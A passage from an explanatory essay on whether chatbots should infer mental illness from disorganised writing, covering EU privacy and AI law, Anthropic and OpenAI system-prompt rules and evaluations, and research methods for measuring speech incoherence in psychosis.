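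The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) applied similar reasoning to health. A competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon because customers had not consented to the processing of health data. The court held that a customer's name, delivery address and order were health data even if the medicine needed no prescription. The customer might be buying for someone else, but a degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer was sufficient. The seller therefore had to ask for explicit consent.

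By this reasoning, a psychosis score attached to an identifiable user is almost certainly health data, however unreliable the score. It is less clear whether the messages are health data before anyone scores them. If any possible deduction counts, nearly every chat log is already sensitive, and the law gives no special reason to object to inference. But a medicine's known uses connect its buyer to an illness, while a digression about bins has no such connection until someone interprets it. A court could reasonably decide that the text becomes health data when a developer scores it for illness. Neither ruling concerned a chatbot, so this remains uncertain. The GDPR also has an exception for protecting the vital interests of someone incapable of consenting, which leaves room to respond to some emergencies.

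The law may soon change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. The member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that their text creates "massive loopholes for AI". One proposed exception, described in ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, would cover sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. This exception would not obviously allow a company to score its users' mental health, and none of the amendments is law yet.

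### The EU AI Act and typed text

The EU AI Act's restrictions on emotion recognition barely apply to typed text. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes, and classes emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk. Both rules cover only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of walking.

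The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* exclude systems that infer emotion from written text from the ban, but treat systems that infer it from keystrokes as using biometric data. The guidelines also state that "identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition". A model that infers psychosis from someone's sentences therefore falls outside these rules both because it analyzes text and because it identifies an illness.

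| What the system uses | What it infers | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Typed words | Emotion | Outside the emotion-recognition rules |
| Typed words | Illness | Outside the emotion-recognition rules |
| Typing rhythm or voice | Emotion | Banned at work and in education, with narrow exceptions; high-risk elsewhere |
| Typing rhythm or voice | Illness | Not emotion recognition, but probably high-risk as biometric categorisation |

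The last row is inferred from an example in the European Commission's *Biometrics*, which classes a system as high-risk if it infers patients' health from their gait and sorts them into categories. Typing rhythm matters here because pressured speech is hard to recognise in text, and a developer might measure typing speed to compensate. That would mean moving from unregulated words to regulated biometric data. Voice products that detect mania face a further difficulty, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not separate mood from emotion.

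The AI Act's ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur that also describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. That law added two unrelated bans and removed nothing already in force, according to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for biometric systems. Opponents of inferring mental states from typed text therefore get far more support from the GDPR than from the AI Act.

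### Keeping inference in the clinic

Opponents of inference in general chatbots could still accept software that looks for signs of illness in speech if the patient has agreed, the setting is clinical and a human makes the decisions. The ELLIPS framework shows what this would involve, although Rocca and colleagues wrote it to help researchers build usable clinical tools, not to argue against chatbots.

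ELLIPS has seven principles. Three come from the Belmont Report, American guidelines for research on human subjects that date from 1978:

- autonomy, which includes informed consent
- beneficence, which means preventing harm and securing benefits
- justice, which means sharing burdens and benefits fairly

The other four come from work by Douglas on the ethics of science:

- responsible scientific inference, which means weighing the consequences of mistakes
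- credit allocation, which means drawing on and crediting the relevant knowledge, including psychiatry's
- transparency about data, methods and limitations
- social responsibility for how others may use the work

The framework turns these into questions for each stage of a project, from choosing what to predict to deploying the finished model. Rocca and colleagues criticise what most existing research chooses to predict. Researchers typically train a model to tell people with one clear diagnosis from people with no psychiatric condition or symptoms. In a study they cite, such models scored up to 0.9 on F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. Models that had to distinguish several diagnoses scored no higher than 0.5. Some of that drop is expected, because choosing among several labels is harder than choosing between two. But clinicians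 face the harder task, and a chatbot's users are more varied than their patients.

Stein and colleagues found that, among Russian speakers, the language measures that best distinguished people with psychosis from healthy people were largely the same ones that distinguished people with depression from healthy people. The measures may have reflected how unwell someone was rather than which illness they had.

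Rocca and colleagues prefer models that estimate particular symptoms and leave the diagnosis to a clinician who knows the patient's history. For example, a patient recovering from psychosis might agree to record a short conversation each week. Software would compare it with the patient's earlier recordings, and a clinician who noticed a change would talk to the patient about it. The patient would know how often the software was wrong and could dispute its results with someone. The results would be protected as part of a medical record.

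### Silence when someone is unwell

Rocca and colleagues cite estimates that one person in eight has a psychiatric condition and that only 10% of them can get mental health care. Anyone who wants to confine inference to clinics has to say what a chatbot should do for people who never reach one, especially when a user is visibly unwell. Suppose someone is asking a chatbot about train times, and their messages become harder to follow over the evening, until any friend reading them would worry. It seems callous for the chatbot to keep answering as if nothing had changed.

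A chatbot that doesn't infer mental states from how users write can still act on what they say. In letters to Congress in April 2026, reported by Medical Economics, the American Medical Association asked for mandatory crisis detection and for the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, to review any chatbot that diagnoses. A developer can meet both demands if crisis detection relies on the content of messages. The chatbot can also say that it is having trouble following and ask what the user means, which gives the user a chance to say that something is wrong.

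This is not enough for someone like the girl whose texts became incoherent during a stroke, who may be unable to explain what is happening. Defenders of the view should make an exception that lets the chatbot warn of a possible medical emergency when a user's grammar suddenly breaks down. The chatbot would not have to name a condition or store anything, so most of the four arguments would have little force against this exception. But defenders should admit that the chatbot would be acting on form.

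The exception doesn't help someone who becomes disorganised over several weeks and never mentions anything alarming. A chatbot that follows this view will give that person clear answers and ask what they mean, but it will not suggest that they might be ill. Some of these people will go without help that a worried friend would have urged them to get.

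## The case for adapting the reply without judging the person

A view between these two positions is that the form of a message can change how a model replies, but does not justify a claim about the writer's mind. People often treat each other this way. Someone who gets a muddled email from a colleague will call and ask what the colleague needs, and would do the same no matter who had sent it.

Even opponents of inference let a chatbot admit that it is having trouble following. Supporters of the middle view go further and treat muddled writing as a reason to change the whole reply. The model can ask what the user meant, preferably in one question that offers the likely readings. It can restate the request as it understands it, so that the user can correct a wrong guess in a word or two. It can use short, plain sentences and give one step at a time, since someone who has trouble keeping track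 of their own message may also have trouble following a long answer. It can also avoid elaborating on loose connections unless the user asks for wordplay. Language models are good at continuing whatever pattern they receive, and a model that adds its own associations to the user's will take the conversation further from what the user wanted.

The main argument for this view is that adapted replies are useful whatever made the message hard to follow. A psychiatrist needs to know the cause because the treatment depends on it, but a model would ask the same clarifying question of a tired parent, someone dictating in a car or someone in a manic episode. So the model doesn't need to estimate how likely illness is. The argument is weaker when the best reply depends on the cause, as with a stroke.

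### One message and four replies

Suppose a user writes, "letter for the landlord by friday, friday is fish, fish can't sign, so the signature swam off, can you put the right one in." The user may want a new letter, or may have a letter with the wrong signature on it. The table gives four possible replies.

| Reply | What the model writes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the form | A full-page letter to the landlord, with a space for a signature | The user wants a new letter, and can easily sort things out if that guess is wrong |
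| Clarify | "I can help with Friday's letter. Do you need a new one, or is the wrong name on one you already have?" | The message has more than one reading |
| Voice concern | "I can help with the letter. Your message was hard to follow, though, and I'd like to check that you're all right." | Writing like this is a sign of trouble often enough to be worth raising |
| Name a condition | "Jumping between ideas like this can be a symptom of mania. Please see a psychiatrist." | The model can tell illness from other causes, and mania from other illnesses |

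A model that ignores the form of a message still has to guess what the user wants. If it guesses wrong, a user who only needed a signature corrected gets a page of unwanted text. Ignoring the form hardly matters with the train message, because the writer obviously wants a train that arrives before lunch on Thursday. On the middle view, the model can simply answer such a message, but it should keep the answer short.

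Asking the user to clarify requires the fewest assumptions, because anyone who reads the landlord message can see that it is ambiguous, and the user can resolve the ambiguity by answering.

Naming a condition assumes far more than the evidence supports, since even trained clinicians could not match writing samples to diagnoses without case histories.

Voicing concern is the difficult case, because asking whether the user is all right implies some reason to doubt it, whereas "Your message was hard to follow" describes only the message. The middle view allows concern when the user's own words supply the reason. If the landlord message had ended "and I haven't slept since Sunday", the model could say that four nights without sleep is worrying. Otherwise, the concern would rest entirely on the message's remarks about fish and signatures.

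### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic has given its chatbot Claude rules that come close to the middle view. The rules are in a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation. Anthropic publishes these prompts on its documentation pages.

The 1 September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to avoid "making claims about any individual's mental state, conditions, or motivation", because Claude depends on what the user tells it and cannot verify it. Claude must also not name a diagnosis the user has not disclosed. But if Claude notices signs that someone is "unknowingly experiencing" symptoms such as mania or psychosis, it should avoid reinforcing the relevant beliefs and share its concerns openly. It can also suggest that the user talk to a professional or someone they trust.

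In many conversations Claude can follow all of these rules. Suppose a user writes that they have not slept for four days and have never felt better. Claude can say that going so long without sleep is worrying and suggest calling a doctor today, without using the word "mania". Anthropic explicitly allows Claude to describe what someone is going through as long as it does not attach a clinical label.

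The rules conflict earlier, when Claude decides whether there is anything to be concerned about. To notice that someone is manic without knowing it, Claude has to conclude something about their mental state that they have not concluded themselves. If the ban on claims covers only what Claude writes, Claude can still draw this conclusion silently, which opponents of inference consider worse than drawing it openly. Claude can never have such a concern to share if the ban also covers its conclusions.

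Sharing the concern with the user raises the same problem. "I'm worried that you may be losing touch with what's real" is a claim about someone's mental state, even though it contains no diagnosis. "I'm worried about you" is vaguer but still implies such a claim. The most workable reading is probably that Claude may treat a suspicion as a reason to speak, but should talk about what the user wrote and admit that the suspicion could be wrong.

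These rules don't mention incoherent writing. They refer to "the relevant beliefs", "false beliefs" and "detachment from reality", which all concern content. The landlord message contains no belief that Claude could reinforce, unless the user literally believes that the signature swam away. But psychiatrists count disorganised speech among the signs of psychosis, so a model that took "signs" in the clinical sense might voice concern because of form alone. Anthropic could add a sentence to clarify whether form counts as a sign.

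### How the rules changed during 2026

The ban on claims about mental states is recent. The Claude Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, already required Claude to share its concerns at signs of mania or psychosis, but it included no rule against claims about mental states and none about diagnosis. Both rules appear in the 28 May prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), where the rule on diagnosis is only that Claude cannot diagnose anyone. Under the prompt issued twelve days later, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), calling a user's experience "depression" also counts as a diagnosis, even in casual conversation, unless the user has raised the label.

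The 9 November prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has no ban on claims about mental states, although Anthropic kept the ban in the Opus 4.8 prompt of the same date, so the tightening was not steady.

| Model and date of prompt | Share concern at signs of mania or psychosis | Avoid claims about mental states | Rule on diagnosis | Avoid paraphrasing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
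| Opus 4.7, 16 April | Yes | No | None | No |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | Yes | Yes | Cannot diagnose | No |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Yes | Yes | Cannot diagnose or name an undisclosed condition | No |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Yes | Yes | Cannot diagnose or name an undisclosed condition | No |
| Opus 4.8, 9 November | Yes | Yes | Cannot diagnose | Yes |
| Opus 5, 9 November | Yes | No | Cannot diagnose | Yes |

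Anthropic may have dropped the ban from the Opus 5 prompt because it conflicts with sharing concerns, or because Opus 5 had already learned to behave that way in training. Anthropic gives no reason in the prompt. The prompt also doesn't show what Anthropic tells newer models such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

The Opus 5 prompt also has a sentence, absent from the others, instructing Claude to put the wellbeing of someone in crisis or distress before the task, because "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". This counts against answering a distressed user as if nothing were wrong, but it doesn't apply to the landlord message, which expresses neither crisis nor distress.

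Some of Anthropic's general advice on style makes it harder to adapt to a disorganised message. In both November prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to generally avoid quoting or paraphrasing users because this can seem rude, but restating the request is one of the simplest ways to check that the model has understood it. In all six prompts, Anthropic also tells Claude to try to address an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. The instruction for Opus 4.7 is stricter, and the model should ask first only when it cannot answer at all without the missing information.

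These rules are sensible for most users, who don't want to answer a series of questions before they get help. But given the landlord message, a model following them would probably write a letter and then ask a question, and the letter might be the wrong one. A draft of two or three lines would be a reasonable compromise.

Under the Opus prompts, Claude should also express its concern directly and avoid "safety assessment questions" if it suspects a mental health crisis. Anthropic does not define these questions. They presumably include asking whether someone plans to hurt themselves, and might include asking about sleep when a user seems manic. The Fable prompts have no such restriction.

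### How much the published prompts reveal

System prompts affect how Claude behaves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, had become worse in some replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai.

But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The prompts also don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, so a companion app that uses Claude may have none of these rules.

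Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts and found a similar gap. Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a conversation that its published prompt did not contain. According to the model's reply when Willison asked about their source, extra blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on. Anthropic can also add reminders during a chat, including one for long conversations. Anthropic may therefore have given some versions of Claude unpublished instructions for handling incoherent messages.

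### OpenAI's guidance and its tests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including those that other developers use through its API. The company calls the document its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) summarises the changes the company made to its Model Spec on 27 October 2025. It says ChatGPT should "avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to distress, and should respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania. Like Anthropic's rules, the summary mentions beliefs but not incoherent writing. Signs of mania could include a flood of loosely connected talk, but OpenAI does not say so.

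More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with the October 2025 changes to ChatGPT. They wrote ideal replies, rated replies from different models and advised on the company's approach. OpenAI also built "taxonomies", detailed guides to good and bad replies, and used them to train and test the model. It measured in three ways how replies changed for users with possible psychosis, mania and similar problems.

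| Measurement | Compared with | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 92% of replies complied with the guides, up from 27% |
| Ratings by clinicians (n = 677) | GPT-4o, an older model | 39% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from recent real use | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | 65% fewer replies that fell short of the guides |

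The automated result is the most impressive, but it probably deserves the least weight. The grader measured compliance with guides that OpenAI wrote and also used to teach the model. On that test, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths, while the clinicians found a drop of about two-fifths. The clinicians compared the new model with a different older one, so the two drops are not directly comparable. OpenAI also chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

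The clinicians also disagreed quite often about which replies were good. They reached the same verdict in 71% to 77% of cases across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on chatbots. If half the replies were good, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a model should voice concern, even when a user expresses delusions.

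These tests show that a company can change how its model responds to apparent illness. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of such illness. But none of the tests measured how ChatGPT handles an incoherent message that contains no alarming beliefs, and they don't show whether asking, restating or simplifying helps a disorganised user.

A sample reply in the same report shows how a model can adapt to content while largely ignoring form. The user is frightened that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and writes "help me help me how do I get it to stop". ChatGPT calmly contradicts the belief, suggests that the user's brain may be overloaded, and recommends talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, without naming a condition. But the reply runs to more than 350 words, with three headings, three lists and a five-step exercise for calming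 down. Someone in that state may not be able to take in so much at once. On the middle view, the model should keep the calm contradiction and the suggestion of help, and cut most of the rest.

### Is adapting already a hidden inference?

Critics can object that a model following the middle view makes the same inference as it would under the other views, but does not state it. A model that switches to short sentences and stops following a user's associations seems to treat the user as someone with disordered thinking. On this account, leaving the inference unstated only makes it harder to dispute.

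A developer can test this by asking whether the model would reply the same way if it were told that the writer was perfectly well. It should still ask the question about the landlord's letter, because the message would still be ambiguous. The question is therefore based only on the message and requires no conclusion about the person.

Some adaptations fail this test. Suppose the user answers clearly that they need a new letter, and then asks a long and lucid question about tenancy law. If the model still replies in very short sentences, it has in effect classified the user instead of adapting to the current message. A model with lasting memory could keep doing this for months. The model should stop adapting when the writing becomes clear again, and a developer should not let it save a note that the user is confused. A user who prefers short answers can ask for them.

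This doesn't answer the objection completely. The middle view limits what a model does with form but cannot guarantee what it computes, so form may still influence a reply in ways nobody intended. Developers would have to test whether the model becomes more guarded or less willing to help after a disorganised message.

### Is unexplained concern evasive?

Someone who reads "I'm a little worried about you, and it might help to talk to a doctor" will want to know why. If the reason is that the model suspects mania, a vague answer is less than honest and also less useful, because the user can't judge whether the worry makes sense.

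A model can usually explain why it adapted its reply without diagnosing the user. It might write, "Your last three messages moved between several subjects, and I couldn't work out what you needed." The user can check this by scrolling up. Unlike a diagnosis, it also leaves room for an explanation such as a bad phone keyboard.

Anthropic has made this harder than it needs to be. In every prompt in the table except the one for Opus 4.7, it tells Claude to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation" when Claude has concerns about someone's mental health. This may be meant to keep Claude from listing a distressed person's odd remarks back to them. But if Claude can neither name a condition nor mention what it noticed, it can say little except that it is worried. One brief, specific observation would be more honest and need not turn into a list.

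Even under the Fable 5.1 rules, Claude can discuss mania with a user who asks directly whether they might be manic, because the user raised the label themselves. Claude still can't diagnose them, but it can explain the symptoms and why a doctor might want to know about their sleep. This helps less with the people supporters of early detection worry about most, since someone who doesn't realise they are ill is unlikely to ask.

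### Can simple replies condescend?

An engineer who writes in fragments while fixing a server does not want Claude to explain things as if to a child. A wrong guess about someone's abilities can insult them even if the model never states it. Anthropic's prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 tell Claude to avoid negative assumptions about people's abilities and to treat users as capable adults unless it suspects they are children.

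Much of this risk comes from treating a short reply and a simplified one as the same thing. A model should simplify the structure of its answer without changing the substance. For example, it can put one question or instruction in each message and still use the engineer's technical terms. It can also be brief with everyone, as Anthropic already asks of Fable 5.1 to avoid overwhelming people. A disorganised user then gets much the same treatment as anyone else.

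Repeated clarifying questions become condescending, or at least tiresome. After one failed attempt, the model would do better to guess what the user means and say that it is guessing. If the next few messages are still impossible to follow, it can say so and ask whether someone nearby could help the user write down what they need. That suggestion makes no claim about the user's mind. It would suit someone struggling with a second language or a broken keyboard, and it might also bring another person to someone who is having a stroke. But the model makes the suggestion only after several messages, so a model that follows the middle view still needs the exception for a sudden collapse of grammar.

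## How software measures incoherence, and how accurate it is

A model can ask what a muddled message means without measuring how muddled it is. But a developer who wants a model to express concern or send an alert because of how a user's speech is formed needs a reliable way to recognise disordered speech. Psychosis researchers have worked on measuring it for about two decades, mostly with recorded interviews and storytelling tasks. They use four main methods: comparing the meanings of sentences, drawing speech as a network of words, measuring how predictable the words are, and having a language model apply a clinical rating scale.

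### Comparing the meanings of sentences

The oldest method assumes that connected sentences have related meanings. Software turns each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It learns these numbers from large collections of text. "Train" and "platform" tend to occur near the same words, for instance, so their vectors are alike. The software then measures the similarity of two vectors, A and B, as the cosine of the angle between them:

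cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A · B means multiplying the matching numbers in A and B and adding the results, and |A|, the length of A, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number reflects travel and the second clothing.

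- "The train leaves at nine": (1, 0)
- "I wore my jumper on the train": (1, 1)
- "The jumper itched": (0, 1)

For the first two sentences, A · B is 1 and the lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine is about 0.71. It is also about 0.71 for the second and third sentences, and 0 for the first and third.

A coherence score combines many of these comparisons. Researchers have tried several versions, which differ in what they compare each sentence with.

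| Version | Each sentence is compared with |
|---|---|
| First-order coherence | The next sentence |
| Second-order coherence | The sentence after the next one |
| Centroid coherence | The average of all the sentences |
| Cumulative centroid coherence | The average of the sentences so far |

The jumper example has a first-order coherence of 0.71 and a second-order coherence of 0. Someone who drifts in small steps can therefore look coherent by the first measure and incoherent by the second. Bleuler's patient drifted this way in the letter to his mother, and so does the writer of the train message.

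In 1998, Peter Foltz and colleagues proposed measuring coherence with vectors, according to Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Bigger But Not Better*. Elvevåg and colleagues (2007) applied the idea to schizophrenia and found that coherence scores differed between patients and healthy people, and between patients with more and less thought disorder.

Bedi and colleagues (2015) used coherence scores to predict which young people at high risk would develop psychosis. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on all participants but one, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each participant. It was right every time, but the sample was small, and perfect accuracy in a small sample often falls when researchers test new people. Corcoran and colleagues (2018) reached 83% accuracy with an adapted version in a larger, independent group. These results made the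 method look promising, but everyone in both studies was already known to be at high risk, which is rarely true of chatbot users.

### Disordered speech that scores as coherent

Some later studies found the opposite of what the method predicts. Ciampelli and colleagues studied 72 Americans with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders. Those with more disturbed thought produced sentences that were more alike in meaning, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study finds associations between particular speech patterns and particular schizophrenia symptoms* (2026). *Three dimensions of speech coherence in people with early psychosis* found that, among Turkish speakers, neighbouring words were more similar in meaning both in 53 people in a first episode of psychosis and in 64 at very high risk than in 34 healthy people.

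An example in *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* suggests why. A participant describing a picture said it might be dusk, then that it might be morning, then that morning was unlikely, then that it could be morning after all because of when mice are active. The sentences are all about the time of day, so their vectors are similar, but the listener learns very little from them. Thought disorder in that study was also associated with smaller differences in meaning between adjacent sentences.

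In other studies the scores barely differ. *A Computational Approach to Analyzing Disrupted Language in Schizophrenia* (Premananth and Espy-Wilson, 2025) analysed 140 unstructured interviews with 39 people. Average coherence was 0.27 for people with schizophrenia and 0.28 for healthy people. Most of the patients had mild or moderate symptoms, which may explain the small gap, but such patients are more likely than people in hospital with severe psychosis to be chatting with a bot.

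Comparing each sentence with the wider text seems to work better than comparing it with its neighbours. *Reading Between the Lines* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three sets of recordings: phone diaries by 140 people who hear voices, picture descriptions by 72 people in a first episode of psychosis, and accounts of dreams by 43 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. The measure of accuracy was the correlation between the software's scores and human ratings of disorganisation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rank everyone in the same order.

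| Recordings | Comparison with the next sentence | Best comparison with the wider text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phone diaries | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Picture descriptions | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Dreams | 0.26 | 0.35 |

This fits the clinical idea of loss of goal, where each sentence follows from the last but the speech as a whole never reaches its point. The best formula differed between tasks, though, so a developer could not simply take the best one from a single study and use it on chat.

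### Speech as a network of words

Another method ignores meaning and tracks how a speaker returns to the same words. The software draws a dot for each different word and an arrow from each word to the one that follows it. The sentence "the dog saw the cat and the cat ran" produces six dots and eight arrows, two of which run from "the" to "cat".

The software then measures the shape of the network, often by counting the words in the largest group where a path of arrows leads from every word to every other. In this sentence the group has five words. It excludes "ran" because no arrow leads away from it. Speech that keeps returning to earlier words in new combinations produces a large, well-connected network.

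A short text produces a small network whether or not the speaker is ill. To reduce this effect, Stein and colleagues measured networks inside a moving window of 100 words. But their Russian-speaking patients averaged only 93 words per task, so the window often held a whole answer and could not have removed the effect of length.

### Predictable and surprising words

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. A researcher takes the probabilities of the words the speaker actually used, multiplies them together, and raises the product to the power of −1/n, where n is the number of words:

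perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a language model gives four words in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. If the third word is a strange one with a probability of 0.01 and the others stay the same, the product falls to 1/3,200 and the perplexity rises to about 7.5.

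One strange word raises perplexity much less in a long text. If the original four probabilities repeat for 100 words and a single 0.5 drops to 0.01, perplexity rises only from 2.8 to 2.9. Li and colleagues therefore used a sliding window. They calculated perplexity for the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words), moved the window along by one token, and repeated this until the end of the transcript. Each transcript's score was the highest perplexity in any window.

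They tried this on 310 of the phone diaries, which raters had scored for derailment from 0 to 4, and on interviews with 39 men with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. In the diaries, the perplexity of the whole recording was unrelated to the ratings, but the highest perplexity in any 64-token window correlated with them at 0.44 to 0.49, depending on the model. Disorganisation seems to show up in short stretches, which fits how people in the diaries and interviews often go off course and come back.

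Li and colleagues also reported that small models were better at this than large ones. They compared eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with a Llama model that has 405 billion. In the interviews, Llama's correlation was 0.25 with a 64-token window, while the Pythia models reached 0.35 to 0.43. In the diaries, the best Pythia model scored only slightly higher than Llama (0.49 versus 0.46), and the two smallest Pythia models scored slightly lower than Llama. When the researchers averaged all the windows instead of taking the highest, Llama did best on the diaries, so the evidence that small models are better comes mainly from the 39 interviews.

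Li and colleagues suggest that large models are trained on so much text that they can predict even disordered speech. If so, the broad training that helps a chatbot understand the train message also makes its perplexity a poor sign of disorganisation. A developer could instead measure perplexity with a small model run alongside the chatbot. But neither set of recordings included a healthy comparison group, and the researchers set no cut-off, so the study cannot show how many well people such a model would flag.

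### Adding pauses and tone of voice

Researchers can use pauses, loudness and pitch as well as words. Chen and colleagues measured the silences between sentences in their three sets of recordings. Pauses alone predicted the ratings of disorganisation almost as well as meaning did. Combining the two raised the average correlation from 0.41 to 0.46.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well their software found severe cases, which they defined as the most disorganised fifth of each set. They averaged the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, over the possible cut-offs. The combined system scored 0.55, well above the score of about 0.20 expected from random guessing. So even among patients, where one recording in five counted as severe, not much more than half of the flags would be right on average.

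Transcript length may explain part of the pause result. In the diaries, disorganisation correlated with the number of pauses (0.51) and with the length of the transcript (0.44), and people who talk for longer pause more often.

The Dutch part of the project by Ciampelli and colleagues collected 773 recordings from 356 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, each recorded on up to six occasions. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the researchers reduced the speech to 11 features, including loudness, sentence length and changes in sentiment, and linked these to individual symptoms. Patients with blunted emotions, for example, spoke more quietly and in shorter sentences. The researchers hope to use this to monitor people who already have a diagnosis. The Dutch part does not estimate how often the same features occur in people who are well.

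The largest study of this kind, *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (He, Kirdun and colleagues, 2026), pooled recordings of 453 patients from ten countries and predicted symptom ratings from the sound of their speech, without using the words. PANSS, the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, rates each symptom from 1 to 7. For conceptual disorganisation, the item closest to disordered speech, predictions were typically off by about 1.1 points per patient. Patients' ratings at most sites varied by only about a point around their average, so always guessing the average might do nearly as well. Errors were larger when symptoms were more severe.

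Earlier studies were much smaller. Of the 14 that He and colleagues found on predicting individual symptoms from speech, 11 had fewer than 50 patients.

### Asking a language model to apply a clinical scale

The newest method is to give a language model a transcript and a rating scale. The prompt includes a definition of a symptom, the meaning of each score and an instruction to use only evidence in the transcript. The model returns a score and a short explanation. A general chatbot could adopt this method most easily because it needs no extra software.

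Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), many of them at Oxford and King's College London, tested 11 models in this way in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*. They used 678 transcripts of interviews with 373 people aged 12 to 30, about three-quarters of whom were at high risk of psychosis. The rest were healthy volunteers. The models scored up to 15 symptoms for each person, and the researchers used the scores to decide whether the person met the criteria for high risk.

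The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, classified 80% of visits correctly. Always answering "high risk" would already have been correct for about 63% of visits, because that share met the criteria. The model flagged 93% of the visits that met the criteria (its sensitivity), but it also wrongly flagged 42% of those that did not, which gives a specificity of 58%.

The researchers examined the 15 model ratings that differed most from the human ones. In about half of them, the model had treated an ordinary experience as a symptom. For example, it might give a high suspiciousness score to someone who was worried about being bullied.

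Even this test provides little evidence of how well the model judges form. Only one of the 15 symptoms was disorganised communication. The interviewers asked directly about experiences such as hearing voices or feeling watched, so the model was mostly judging content that their questions had drawn out.

Chen, Horga and Escola (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, came closer to testing the form of speech. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rate 24 symptoms in transcripts from 409 people at high risk of psychosis. On structured interviews, agreement between the model's total scores and the clinicians' was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This was about as high as agreement among clinicians in an earlier study. On open interviews, where people talked more freely, agreement fell to 0.42 for English speakers, and the model rated them as less ill than clinicians did.

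In the structured interviews, conceptual disorganisation was one of the three symptoms that o3-mini rated least accurately, and the model rated it too high. In the open interviews it was not among the worst, perhaps because the model gave lower scores in general. The model was also less accurate on symptoms the interviewer had to observe than on those patients reported, such as hallucinations. Disorganised speech usually has to be observed, because people who have it are unlikely to report it.

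In *Prompt-based justification and scoring with large language models*, Francese and De Santis (2026) had a model rate interviews with 33 people with schizophrenia on a 30-item scale of thought and language disorder. For 26 of the items, the model was good at judging whether the sign was present, with F1 scores above 0.80. Clinicians found its explanations sound. But some of the high scores were for signs that hardly any patient showed, such as invented words, and a model can do well on those by nearly always answering "absent".

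Developers can try to improve such ratings by showing the model examples that clinicians have scored, but the model may not learn from the scores. *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026) tested this with an autism assessment. The model's agreement with clinicians was modest, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced every example's score with a wrong one, agreement was still 0.23. The study covered only 48 children and one model, so it doesn't prove that examples never help, but it suggests that developers should check whether the model is learning from the scores.

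### Do these measures beat counting words?

A complicated measure of speech is only worth using if it works better than a simple one. Stein and colleagues compared 51 measures, including sentence similarity, word networks and a form of perplexity. They used three simple benchmarks, which were the number of words, the number of sentences and the average sentence length.

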